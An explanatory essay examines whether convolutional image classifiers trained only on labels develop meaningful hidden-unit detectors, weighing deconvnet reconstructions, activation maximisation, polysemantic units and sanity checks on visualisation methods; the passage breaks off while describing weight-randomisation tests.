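# Do networks trained only on labels learn meaningful detectors? Layer-by-layer visualisation and the tests that followed

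## What exactly is claimed, and what would count as evidence?

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into a prediction by passing it through a stack of layers, each of which measures how well a set of small patterns matches the output of the layer below. These networks became the standard tool for classifying photographs after 2012, when *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) described the network now called AlexNet. A variant of it won that year's contest on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs. The correct label was missing from the variant's five best guesses on 15.3% of the test images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

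An error rate doesn't show how the network arrives at its answers. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) published pictures of what activates the hidden layers of a very similar network. The pictures showed corners and colour edges in the second layer, dog faces in the fourth, and keyboards in the fifth. They concluded that the learned features are "far from random, uninterpretable patterns". Many readers drew a larger conclusion from these pictures, that training on class labels alone produces detectors for meaningful things. That claim combines several others, and evidence for one often doesn't support the rest.

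### The parts of a convolutional classifier

Zeiler and Fergus's network takes a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. Its first layer has 96 filters, each with a 7-by-7 grid of weights for each of the three colour channels, or 147 weights. At one position in the image, the network multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, then adds up the products and a constant. A large sum means the patch resembles the filter's pattern. The network then shifts the filter by two pixels and repeats the calculation until it has covered the image, an operation called convolution. The network uses the same 147 weights at every position, so a filter that matches a slanted edge matches it anywhere in the image, and the network needs far fewer parameters than one with separate weights for every pixel.

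Rectification, or ReLU, then replaces every negative sum with zero: relu(x) = max(x, 0). Next, max pooling keeps only the largest value in each 3-by-3 neighbourhood, with neighbourhoods spaced two positions apart. This halves the resolution and makes the result less sensitive to small shifts of the image. The network also rescales the values across filters, but this matters little here. Each filter then has a 55-by-55 grid of numbers, called its activation map. A filter together with its map is one unit of the layer.

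The filters of the second layer run over all 96 maps at once, so a second-layer unit can respond to a combination of edges and colours. Layers three to five work in the same way. The network then flattens the last set of maps into a list of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers and feeds it to two fully connected layers, where every unit has its own weight for every input. Units in these layers no longer correspond to positions in the image, and each has a single value for the whole image. All the layers between the image and the final scores are called "hidden" layers. Later networks are deeper, but Hadji and Wildes (2018), in *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?*, describe most of them as variations on the same building blocks.

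A unit's receptive field is the region of the input image that can affect its value at one position. It grows with depth. In AlexNet, the first filters are 11 pixels wide and move in steps of 4, and pooling takes the largest of three neighbouring positions in each direction, so one pooled value depends on a square 11 + 4 + 4 = 19 pixels wide. In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) did the same calculation for later layers of this architecture and got 67 pixels after the second pooling step and 195 after the last one, which is most of the image. To measure how much of that region matters in practice, they covered small patches of an image, one at a time, and recorded how much each unit's response changed. For the last pooled layer, the effective region was about 70 pixels wide, roughly a third of the theoretical width.

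### What training on labels asks for

The final layer produces a score s_c for each of the 1,000 classes c. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, giving class c the probability exp(s_c) divided by the sum of exp(s_j) over all classes j. Training uses the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the correct class. The loss is zero when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is one half, and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred.

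The training procedure takes a small batch of images, computes how a slight change in each weight would affect the loss, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Zeiler and Fergus repeated this for 70 passes through 1.3 million images, which took around 12 days on one graphics card. This kind of training is discriminative because it adjusts the network only to predict the right label for each input.

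The surprise in the claim lies in how little this procedure specifies about the hidden layers. Take a hidden unit whose value at some position is a. The effect of a on the loss is

∂L/∂a = Σ_c (p_c − t_c) · ∂s_c/∂a,

where t_c is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other. In words, the unit's value should rise if that would push up the score of the right label relative to the wrong ones, and fall if it would do the opposite. Nothing in the sum refers to fur, snouts or wheels. Two networks that output the same probabilities have the same loss, however different their hidden layers are.

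Labels also provide little information. Krizhevsky and colleagues note that with 1,000 classes, each training example imposes only 10 bits of constraint on the mapping from image to label. The 1.2 million training images therefore supply about 12 million bits, while the network has 60 million parameters.

Good hidden features also may not be ones that people have words for. Zhou and colleagues observe that we name the mouth, eyes and nose as parts of a face, but the parts most useful for recognising a face may be different, and many arbitrary ways of dividing an object into parts could give similar accuracy. They think scenes are a clearer case, because the objects in a scene largely define it. When they removed as much as possible from bedroom photographs while a scene classifier still recognised a bedroom, the bed remained in 87% of cases. Nameable hidden units are therefore less surprising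 for some tasks than for others.

There was also a historical reason for surprise. Krizhevsky and colleagues recall in a prologue to a later reprint of their paper that most computer vision researchers had believed a vision system needed careful design by hand. Many neural network researchers expected good features to need unsupervised pre-training. In this method, as Hadji and Wildes describe it, researchers train the first layer to reconstruct unlabelled images, use its outputs as inputs for training the next layer, and add labels only at the end, to fine-tune the whole stack. *Practical recommendations for gradient-based training of deep architectures* (2012) held that pre-training followed by fine-tuning usually generalises better than purely supervised training from a random start.

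The expectation was already weakening. *Representation Learning* (2012), a review of the field, cites findings that unsupervised pre-training brought little or no improvement when labelled data were plentiful and training ran long enough. Krizhevsky and colleagues left pre-training out to simplify their experiments, "even though we expect that it will help". Zeiler and Fergus also trained their network without an unsupervised stage. They reused the features it had learned from labels, and contrasted this with unsupervised pre-training.

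### Five claims in one

The sentence "networks trained only on labels learn meaningful detectors" can be true in some of the following respects and false in others.

1. Units respond to nameable things. This gains support if people who know nothing about the network agree on a name for the images that excite a unit, and if the name then predicts how the unit responds to fresh images. Disagreement about the name would count against it. So would the discovery that people find equally convincing names for units in a network with random weights. Numbers matter too, since a handful of nameable units among thousands would be a much smaller finding than the pictures suggest.

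2. Later layers respond to more abstract things. The difficulty is that receptive fields grow with depth by construction. A unit with a 19-pixel field cannot take in a dog that fills the photograph, whatever its weights are, so a shift from small patterns to large ones is weak evidence. Better evidence would be a late unit that keeps responding to dogs as pose, colour and lighting change, and stops when the dog is gone but a patch of similar fur remains. If late units turned out to follow the fur, the claim would fail even though every picture showed a dog.

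3. Single units, and not arbitrary directions, carry the meaning. A direction is a weighted combination of the units in a layer, say 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another; a single unit is the special case with one non-zero weight. There is some reason to expect single units to be special, because rectification and pooling act on each of them separately. There is also reason to doubt it, because the next layer takes weighted sums over many units anyway. The test is a comparison. If randomly chosen directions match names as well as single units do, then a picture of a unit shows one direction among many equally good ones.

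4. The network uses these units. A unit could follow dogs faithfully while the weights leading out of it were close to zero. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, raise the question for a unit that is active on trees: is the match a spurious correlation, or does the unit have a causal role? They test this by ablation, which means setting the unit's output to zero, without retraining, and measuring what the network loses. A drop in accuracy confined to the classes where trees matter would support the claim. No drop at all would count against it, though not decisively, since other units may carry the same information.

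5. Label training is the cause. Only a comparison between networks can show this: the same architecture and the same images, with different labels, shuffled labels or none. If the meaningful units vanish without labels, the claim stands. If they appear regardless, the credit belongs to the images or the architecture, and Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2012), in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, had already reported a face-selective unit in a network that never received a label. It also matters which labels one means. Zhou and colleagues report object units in a network whose labels named only scenes, so even a positive answer need not mean that the network had a label for the thing its unit responds to.

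A convincing picture bears mainly on whether units respond to nameable things, and it shows only a small part of the evidence even for that. For each unit they display, Zeiler and Fergus show the nine strongest responses across a validation set of 50,000 images. If all nine are dog faces, that is good evidence that dog faces can excite the unit strongly, but it doesn't show how many other dog faces produce no response or what else produces a moderately strong one.

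The pictures are even weaker evidence for the remaining claims. Pictures from successive layers suggest growing abstraction, but they cannot separate it from the growth of the receptive field. Pictures of single units offer no comparison with other directions in activation space. They show what comes into a unit but not what later layers do with its output, and they come from a network with one training history. Later methods name units far more systematically, such as *Network Dissection* (2017), which scores a unit by comparing where it is active with where annotated concepts lie in the image. A better name still does not establish that the network uses the unit or that the labels produced it.

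### Two senses of "detector"

Much of the disagreement in this literature is about what "detector" means. Suppose we count a unit as active on an image when its response exceeds a chosen threshold. The hit rate (also called recall) is the share of dog images on which the unit is active, and the false-alarm rate is the share of all other images on which it is active. In the weak sense, a unit is a dog detector if its hit rate is clearly above its false-alarm rate. In the strong sense, it must be active on nearly all dog images and almost no others.

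A unit can easily qualify as a detector in the weak sense and still fall far short of the strong one. Bau and colleagues describe a unit in a scene classifier that is active on airplanes, although none of the training labels was "airplane". On ImageNet, a simple threshold on the unit's response separated the two airplane classes from the other object classes with 85.6% balanced accuracy, which is the average of the hit rate and the rate of correct rejections. That is impressive for a single unit trained without airplane labels, but it still allows many false alarms. Suppose the unit has the same error rate on airplanes as on other images, and apply it to 50,000 images spread evenly over 1,000 classes, of which 100 images show airplanes. It would pick out about 86 of the airplanes, along with some 7,200 images of other things.

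Zhou and colleagues showed people the 60 images that activated a unit most and, when sorting units by type of concept, kept those for which more than 75% of the images fitted the name. This tests precision, the share of a unit's strong responses that fall on the named thing. It covers only the unit's strongest responses, so a unit can pass while missing most instances of the thing. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, describe a range of standards. The strictest is the "grandmother cell", a unit that responds more strongly to every member of a category than to any non-member. A more moderate standard requires some threshold at which the unit is active on most members of the category and members account for more of its activity than non-members do. They concede that the choice is "a terminological point", so two groups could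 agree on every measurement of a unit and still disagree about whether it is an object detector.

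## What did the layer-by-layer pictures show?

In the first layer of a convolutional network, a filter's weights multiply pixels directly, so displaying the weights as colours shows the pattern the filter matches. From the second layer on, filters multiply the outputs of other units, and people can learn very little from seeing their weights displayed this way, so most earlier pictures of image networks had stopped at the first layer.

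Researchers found two ways around this obstacle. The deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, starts from a real photograph and traces a unit's response back to the pixels that caused it. This method produced the 2013 pictures of dog faces and keyboards. Activation maximisation starts from an arbitrary image, usually noise, and adjusts the pixels until the unit responds as strongly as possible.

### Tracing a response back to the pixels

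Zeiler and Fergus begin by running a photograph through the network in the usual way. At each max-pooling step, the program records which position in each neighbourhood held the largest value. They call these records "switches". They then pick one activation, say the response of a fourth-layer unit at one position, and set every other value in that layer to zero. From there the program works down towards the pixels, one layer at a time, using up to three operations:

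1. Unpooling. The deconvnet puts each value back at the position recorded by the switch and fills the rest of the neighbourhood with zeros. Layers without pooling skip this step.
2. Rectification. The deconvnet replaces negative values with zero, because the activations it is reconstructing were never negative.
3. Filtering. The deconvnet applies the layer's own filters in transposed form, which in practice means flipping each one vertically and horizontally. Each value then lays down a copy of the filter's pattern, multiplied by that value, over the positions the filter had covered. Overlapping copies add up.

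The last round produces the picture, an array the size of the input image. The deconvnet has no weights of its own and involves no further training.

A row of four pixels is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the pixel values be 3, 1, 4, 2, and let the filter have the weights −1 and 2, so that it matches a step from dark to bright. At its three possible positions the filter gives

- −1·3 + 2·1 = −1
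- −1·1 + 2·4 = 7
- −1·4 + 2·2 = 0

Rectification turns these sums into 0, 7, 0. Max pooling over all three keeps the 7, and the switch records that it came from the second position. In the other direction, the deconvnet starts with 7 and unpools it to 0, 7, 0. Rectification changes nothing, and the transposed filter places 7 × (−1, 2) on the second and third pixels. The result is 0, −7, 14, 0, a dark pixel next to a bright one where the filter matched best.

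In this example, the image supplied only the pattern's position and strength, and the filter supplied the pattern itself. Over several layers, the image contributes more because its switches determine how the patterns of many lower filters fit together. The final picture therefore resembles a piece of the original photograph, with some structures emphasised and others missing.

The method also resembles back-propagation, the procedure that computes rates of change during training. In the example, the rates at which the pooled value changes with each pixel are 0, −1, 2, 0, which is the same picture divided by 7. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) showed in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* that the resemblance is general. The deconvnet and back-propagation perform the same operation for convolution and max pooling. They differ only at rectification, and this difference affects how far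 the pictures can be trusted. Back-propagation lets a signal through where the unit was active on the way up, whatever the signal's sign, while the deconvnet lets it through where the signal coming down is positive, even if the unit was inactive.

### The pictures of 2013

Zeiler and Fergus applied the deconvnet to a random subset of the units in layers 2 to 5. For each unit, they found the nine strongest responses among the validation images, projected each one down to pixels separately, and printed the reconstructions beside the matching image patches. Because they chose the units at random, the display wasn't a selection of the most attractive cases, but they did choose which examples from it to discuss in the text.

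Layer 2 units responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours. Layer 3 units responded to similar textures, such as mesh patterns, and one responded to text. Layer 4 units varied more and were more specific to particular classes. One unit's nine reconstructions showed dog faces with exaggerated eyes and noses, and another's showed birds' legs. Layer 5 showed entire objects in varied poses, including keyboards and dogs.

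Each unit's reconstructions generally looked more alike than its photographs did. The most instructive case is a layer 5 unit whose nine photographs seem to have little in common. The reconstructions show the grass in the background, whereas someone with only the photographs would probably look for a link between the objects in the foreground. Grass is nameable, so this unit supports the claim that units respond to nameable things. But it also shows that a unit in the last convolutional layer can respond to a background texture, even though its receptive field is large enough to take in an object.

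They also made pictures of a random set of units at eight points during training, from the first pass through the data to the 64th. The lower layers settled within a few passes, while the upper ones took shape only after 40 to 50. The architecture was the same throughout, so this is some evidence that training produced the structure in the upper layers. It can't show that the labels in particular were responsible, since every version had trained on labels. Each picture also shows only a unit's strongest response at that point in training, so it can change abruptly when a different image begins to produce the strongest response.

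The pictures also helped improve a network. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised AlexNet, they found that its first-layer filters covered very fine and very coarse patterns with little in between, and that its second layer contained aliasing artefacts, false patterns caused by sampling the image too coarsely. They shrank the first-layer filters from 11 pixels to 7 and moved them in steps of 2 instead of 4. The share of validation images whose correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses fell from 18.1% in their replication of AlexNet to 16.5%. This evidence that the pictures were informative covers only the first two layers, where few people doubt what the units respond to.

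### Covering up parts of the image

A reconstruction of a dog's face implies that the face caused the unit's response. Zeiler and Fergus tested this by sliding a grey square across three test images. At each position, they recorded the probability of the correct class, the most probable label, and the total activity of the layer 5 unit that had responded most strongly to the uncovered image.

In an image of a Pomeranian with a ball, the strongest unit responded to the dog's face, and its activity fell when the square covered the face. The probability of "pomeranian" also fell, and the network predicted "tennis ball" when the face was hidden but the ball was still visible. In an image of a car, the strongest unit responded to text on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class was most sensitive to covering the wheel. In an image with several objects, the strongest unit responded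 to faces, but the correct classification depended on a dog.

They concluded that the reconstructions correspond to the image structure that stimulates a unit, and that this validated their other pictures. The experiment is good evidence for the three units tested, because it changed the image and measured the effect, but it is weaker evidence for all the other units. A grey square also removes shape, colour and texture together, so the test can show where the relevant structure lies but not whether a unit responds to a face or to the fur on it.

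I think the more useful result is that, in two of the three images, the most active unit was not responding to what the answer depended on. Zeiler and Fergus explain the third image by noting that the classifier uses several units. A picture of the most active unit can therefore be accurate and still be a poor guide to the network's decision.

In their other test, they checked whether the network responds in the same way to the same part of different dogs. They took five photographs of dogs facing the camera and masked the same feature in each, for example the left eye. For each image, they subtracted the layer's values after masking from its values before, and kept only the sign of each difference. They compared the signs for every pair of dogs and counted the disagreements. If masking the left eye pushes the same units in the same direction in every dog, the count is low. For comparison,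 they also masked random parts of the dogs.

| Masked region | Layer 5 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Right eye | 0.067 ± 0.007 | 0.069 ± 0.015 |
| Left eye | 0.069 ± 0.007 | 0.068 ± 0.013 |
| Nose | 0.079 ± 0.017 | 0.069 ± 0.011 |
| Random region | 0.107 ± 0.017 | 0.073 ± 0.014 |

Zeiler and Fergus took the layer 5 column to show "some degree of correspondence" between parts. Five dogs give only ten pairs, and each dog appears in four of them, so these are not ten independent measurements. The paper doesn't say what the ± figures stand for. Taken at face value, the layer 5 ranges for the eyes don't overlap with the range for the random regions, but the range for the nose does.

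The test also doesn't rule out a simpler explanation based on position. Dogs photographed from the front probably have their eyes in similar places in the frame, whereas the random regions presumably fell in different places. Layer 5 units still correspond to positions in the image, so masking the same place in each photograph would tend to change the same values even if no unit responded to eyes. Masking a fixed spot away from the eyes and nose in all five photographs would have been a useful control, but the paper reports no such control.

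In layer 7 the difference almost disappears. Zeiler and Fergus suggest that the upper layers may be separating breeds, which would make shared parts less important. But the scores for the eyes barely change between the two layers, while the score for random regions falls from 0.107 to 0.073. That would fit the explanation from position, since layer 7 is fully connected and its units have no positions, although scores from such different layers may not be directly comparable. Five photographs are too few to decide between these explanations. At most, they make it plausible that layer 5 responds consistently to eyes in frontal dog portraits.

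### Building an image to excite a unit

Activation maximisation is older than these pictures. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, stated it as an optimisation problem:

x* = argmax h(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

Here x is an image, h(x) is the resulting activation of the chosen unit, and ‖x‖ is the overall size of the pixel values, which must equal a fixed number ρ. The network's weights stay fixed. The program starts from random pixels, computes how a small change in each pixel would affect the activation, and moves all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises it. It then rescales the pixel values so that ‖x‖ equals ρ again, and repeats these steps until the activation barely grows.

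Without the limit on size, the program could keep raising the contrast forever, because a first-layer unit responds in proportion to contrast. With the limit, the best input for a first-layer unit is a scaled copy of its own filter, as one would hope. Deeper units have no such formula, and the search may stop at a local optimum, an image that no small change improves even though a better one exists.

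Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks trained without labels on handwritten digits and on patches of natural images 12 pixels wide. They ran the search from nine random starts, and for a given third-layer unit most runs ended in roughly the same pattern. Some third-layer patterns from the digit networks looked like pseudo-digits, and some units in one of the natural-image networks responded to corners. But with patches 20 pixels wide, the search no longer settled on one pattern.

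In these early results, patterns grew more complex from layer to layer in networks trained without labels, and Erhan and colleagues report similar observations after supervised training. The same kind of progression in the later pictures of AlexNet therefore doesn't, by itself, show that labels produced it.

Simonyan and colleagues brought the method to ImageNet classifiers, with a slightly different objective:

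I* = argmax [S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²]

S_c(I) is the score for class c before the softmax, and the second term penalises large pixel values, with λ setting how heavily. They maximised the score rather than the probability because lowering the scores of other classes can also raise the probability of class c. Their images were understandable, but different aspects of a class appeared mixed in a single image.

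They applied it to the network's output units. Training explicitly raises a class's output on images of that class, so a recognisable picture of an output unit is much less surprising than one of a hidden unit. Supporting the claim about learned detectors requires pictures of the hidden layers.

### How much of the picture comes from the prior?

Without further restrictions, activation maximisation on a large classifier usually produces an image that activates the unit strongly but looks like noise. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, tentatively suggest one reason. In the networks they examined, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, against 5.4 for the five filters for the finest patterns. The next layer may need larger weights on the fine filters to make use of both, and those weights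 would then amplify fine detail when the program works back to the pixels.

The usual remedy is an image prior, a rule that favours images resembling natural ones. Yosinski and colleagues built theirs into each step of the search:

x ← r(x + η · ∂a/∂x)

The program changes the image slightly in the direction that raises the activation, then applies an operation that makes the result slightly more natural. It uses four such operations: shrinking all pixel values, blurring the image, setting the faintest pixels to zero, and setting to zero the pixels that contribute least to the activation.

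The researchers tried 300 random combinations of settings for the prior, reviewed the resulting images and kept four combinations. Human judgement of which pictures looked recognisable therefore helped to choose the prior. The setting used for the pictures of all eight layers blurred the image every four steps, shrank the pixel values very slightly and set no pixels to zero, so some of the smoothness must come from the prior and not from the units.

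*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) places the available priors on a scale. Without a prior, the search produces noise. Penalising fine detail removes much of the noise but also discourages sharp edges that may be important to the unit's response. Another option is to shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.

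A stronger prior is a second model that has learned what natural images look like. It gives the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior. Real photographs are at the far end of the scale. They look natural, but they also contain things that merely accompany the cause of a response, such as the foreground objects in Zeiler and Fergus's photographs, where the feature was responding to the grass behind them.

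I think the choice of prior involves an awkward trade-off when judging whether units are meaningful. Pictures made with a weak prior depend more on the network itself but are harder to recognise, while a strong prior can make almost anything look like a familiar object. A recognisable picture is therefore better evidence of a meaningful unit when the prior was simple. The priors of 2015 and 2017 were fairly simple, and the pictures of hidden units made with them still contained eyes, wheels and faces.

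### Faces and text without a label for either

Yosinski and colleagues also wrote a program that displays the activation maps of every layer as a network processes live webcam video. Users can move objects in front of the camera and watch which units respond. The network was almost identical to AlexNet and was trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

Unit 151 in layer 5 responded to faces. ImageNet has no face class, though many of its photographs contain faces. The unit's nine strongest training images were all human faces, but it also responded to a cat and to lions in other inputs. It kept responding as scale, pose, lighting and context changed. Other units in layers 4 and 5 responded to text, flowers and fruit, and ImageNet has no explicit text class either. The researchers' explanation is that faces and text give the network partial information that helps it choose among the classes that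 do exist.

That explanation is reasonable, but they didn't test it by removing the unit or changing the labels. The observation is still valuable. It agrees with the object units that Zhou and colleagues found in a network trained only on scene labels, and the webcam lets viewers explore a unit's responses more actively than nine fixed photographs do. But this is still visual inspection, and they don't report how often unit 151 missed faces or responded to other objects. The pictures of hidden units in the main paper are hand-picked, as they acknowledge, though they also published one for every unit in the convolutional layers. They add that not all units correspond to natural parts.

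Their own material shows that a unit's nine strongest images can mislead. Layer 5 unit number 2 responds most strongly to dog faces, and nothing in its top nine images suggests that it responds to anything else. On the webcam, however, it also responded to flowers printed on a blanket. The synthesised images partly hinted at this second response, but an analysis based only on the nine photographs and their deconvnet reconstructions would have missed it.

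### Units with several kinds of trigger

A single synthesised image has a similar weakness because it shows one way of exciting a unit when there may be many. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, addressed this by choosing the image from which activation maximisation starts. For an output unit, they took the roughly 1,300 training images of its class and recorded the 4,096 values each produced in layer 7. They reduced each set of values to a point in a plane, with similar images near one another, and divided the points into ten clusters. For each cluster, they averaged the 15 images nearest its centre and started activation maximisation from the blurred result.

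For the "grocery store" output, the ten searches gave distinct pictures, including rows of produce, a scene with a cashier and a shopfront. For "bell pepper", they gave red, yellow and green peppers, alone or in groups. Nguyen and colleagues call these different kinds of trigger "facets". The result also limits what one can infer from Erhan's nine random starts. Different starts may produce the same pattern because it is the easiest to reach, even if other patterns also excite the unit.

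To study hidden units, they used the 1,000 validation images that activated each unit most. Layers 1 and 2 had no noticeable facets. From layer 3 the facets differed slightly in rotation, pose and colour, and in higher layers they differed in the number and kind of objects. This fits the idea that units in later layers tolerate larger changes in the image, although the displayed examples are again hand-picked.

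In the fully connected layers, the facets became harder to name. The picture for one layer 6 unit seemed to combine a turtle and a scuba diver, and the 15 images that activated it most strongly also included whales and sharks. The unit might have a single broad meaning, such as "something underwater", or it might mix several things. The clustering may also have failed to separate distinct facets. Nguyen and colleagues examined such units with the deconvnet and one other tracing method, but neither settled the question.

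The starting images also call for some caution, because they come from real photographs and supply the colours and layout. But they don't determine the whole result. Starting from an average of stuffed peppers, the search produced something closer to a whole pepper. For one hidden unit, it turned both a photocopier and a truck into something like a yellow dog. The number of facets that appear depends partly on the number of clusters, which the experimenters set by hand.

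*Feature Visualization* describes a simpler approach that doesn't need photographs as a starting point. The program optimises several images at once and adds a reward for making them different from one another. The network was GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1, a deeper ImageNet classifier than AlexNet. Without the reward, optimising an image to activate one middle-layer unit produced what looked like the top of a dog's head, with two eyes. With the reward, some images had no eyes and one contained curves bending the other way. The images had mostly the texture of fur in common. Photographs broadly confirmed this reading, and one that activated the unit showed a spoon with a texture and colour like dog fur.

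This case is strong evidence against naming a unit from one picture. The picture accurately showed what the search had found, but the obvious name for the unit was still wrong. Generating several different images addresses this problem, but requiring them to differ can introduce unrelated details, sometimes including eyes.

No single name fits another GoogLeNet unit, number 55 in layer mixed4e. With the diversity reward, the program produced images of cats, foxes and cars for it. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the same unit's triggers as cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They argue that the unit isn't responding to some subtle feature that cats and cars share, since the synthesised images contain whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts. They call such units "polysemantic" and say that networks often contain them.

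### Seven arguments for one kind of unit

By 2020, even the researchers most optimistic about meaningful units wanted evidence beyond pictures. Olah and colleagues say the research community was divided over whether such units exist. Their most carefully argued example is a family of GoogLeNet units that respond to curved lines and boundaries with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit responding most strongly to a different orientation. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves.

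Only two of the seven arguments rely on the kinds of picture discussed so far. Curves reliably appear in images synthesised to excite the units and in the ImageNet photographs that strongly excite them. Olah and colleagues then drew artificial curves with varied orientation, curvature and background. Each unit responded to curves near its expected orientation, but did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. When they rotated photographs that excited one unit, its response faded and the unit for the next orientation began to respond.

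The remaining arguments come from the network's weights. The weights leading into a curve unit combine simpler line and curve units along the shape of the curve. The weights leading out connect it to units for circles, spirals and other shapes that contain curves. The researchers also set weights by hand according to this account and obtained units that behaved much like the originals. They concede that some rare second kind of trigger could still exist. The article *Curve Detectors* reports curve-detecting units in every vision model its authors examined in detail, and finds hints of them in Zeiler and Fergus's figures from 2013.

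The evidence for high-level units was weaker. Olah and colleagues describe a unit that they believe responds to dog heads in any pose. They consider a synthesised image together with a set of photographs already quite a strong argument, because the synthesised image shows what can cause a response and the photographs show what does so in practice. They say some of the other tests take much more effort for such units, though they expect the weight-based tests to remain easy to apply. One reason to make that effort is that a unit that looked like a dog-head detector turned out to respond to fur.

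## How far can the pictures be trusted?

A unit's picture can show a dog's face even if dog faces don't generally excite that unit, and this can happen without anyone choosing the picture to mislead. The method might draw a dog's face from any photograph of a dog, whichever unit it starts from. Or the picture might be right about the unit's strongest response but a poor guide to its response to ordinary images.

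### Three rules at a rectifier

The deconvnet and back-propagation treat rectification differently, and a third method, guided backpropagation, combines their two rules. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, introduced it after finding that the deconvnet worked poorly on a network they had built without max pooling. Let y be the value that entered a rectifier on the way up, and R the signal that reaches the same rectifier on the way down. The signal T that continues towards the pixels is then:

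- plain gradient: T = R if y > 0, otherwise 0
- deconvnet: T = R if R > 0, otherwise 0
- guided backpropagation: T = R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0

Four made-up cases show the difference.

| y | R | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| −2 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A negative R means that a higher value at this point would lower the response of the unit under study. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation discard negative R values. Their pictures look much cleaner than the plain gradient, which usually looks like noise, but they are no longer true gradients.

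The deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable structure in the higher layers of the network without pooling, because it had no switches to use. Guided backpropagation produced such structure with or without switches. Springenberg and colleagues also noted that the switches tie a deconvnet picture to one photograph, so the picture doesn't directly show what the unit has learned.

### Getting the photograph back

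In *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) took a photograph of a tabby cat and a trained classifier, VGG-16, and drew pictures for several of the classifier's output units. The plain gradient changed greatly from one class to another, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave almost the same picture for every class, including classes that had nothing to do with cats. This raises the question of how much of the picture comes from the photograph.

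Their explanation begins with a small network whose weights are all random. It has one layer of filters, a rectifier, and a set of output units. Take one patch of the image, y, written as a list of pixel values. Filter i has weights w_i, and a weight V_i connects it to the chosen output. Each method draws the patch as a sum over the filters:

- plain gradient: Σ V_i · w_i, over filters with w_i·y > 0
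- deconvnet: Σ V_i · w_i, over filters with V_i > 0
- guided backpropagation: Σ V_i · w_i, over filters that meet both conditions

Suppose a patch has two pixels, with values (1, 0), and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Each filter occurs twice, once with V = 1 and once with V = −1. Only the first two filters match the patch.

With the plain gradient, each matching filter is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is (0, 0). The deconvnet adds all four filters with V = 1, whether or not they match, and also gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation adds only (1, 1) and (1, −1), which gives (2, 0), twice the original patch.

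This tiny network is untrained. Guided backpropagation still returns the patch because the random filters that happen to match it have, on average, the patch's pattern. With many random filters, the cancellation in the other two methods is incomplete and leaves noise, while guided backpropagation returns an approximate copy of the whole image, patch by patch.

With max pooling, the deconvnet's sum becomes nearly the same as that of guided backpropagation. The switches usually point to positions where a filter matched the image, since the output is zero where it didn't match and a zero is rarely the maximum. They therefore restore the condition w_i·y > 0, which the deconvnet's own rule lacks. They do so imperfectly, which may explain the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures.

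The experiments with random weights came out as predicted. In a convolutional network with 256 random filters and no pooling, only guided backpropagation produced a recognisable image of the cat. After Nie and colleagues added max pooling, the deconvnet did too. In a VGG-16 with random weights, both methods reproduced the photograph in fine detail.

Small filters also improve the picture, because averaging recovers a few pixel values far more easily than many. A fully connected network with 70,000 random hidden units gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 random filters, even though the researchers had shrunk the fully connected network's input image.

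After training, the pictures recover only part of the image. The filters no longer point in all directions, so patches that excite few of them drop out of the picture. In VGG-16 the convolutional layers did this filtering, since pictures from guided backpropagation barely changed when the later, fully connected layers had random weights instead of trained ones. In another test, the researchers altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a type of hat. The gradient picture changed a lot, but the pictures from the other two methods stayed almost the same.

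These results don't transfer directly to Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 pictures. Nie and colleagues drew most of their pictures for output units, and their argument for trained networks relies on the weights into different units of the first fully connected layer having a similar spread. Zeiler and Fergus started from one position of one convolutional unit. But their network had local filters, rectifiers and max pooling, which are enough for a random network to produce a recognisable picture.

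A dog's face in a deconvnet reconstruction is therefore weak evidence by itself, because the patch already contained a dog's face. The parts of the patch that the reconstruction leaves out are more informative. Plain image recovery can't easily explain the layer 5 unit whose pictures kept the grass and dropped the objects in front of it, although the layers below may have done some of the filtering. Reconstructing the same patch from two different units would show how much of the picture is specific to each unit. *Salient Deconvolutional Networks* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) had already reported that some methods of this family discriminate poorly between units.

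### Randomising the weights of a trained network

If a picture explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They drew a picture for a trained network, replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers, and drew it again. They then did the same to the next layer down, and so on until no trained weights remained, measuring at each stage how similar the new picture was to the original.

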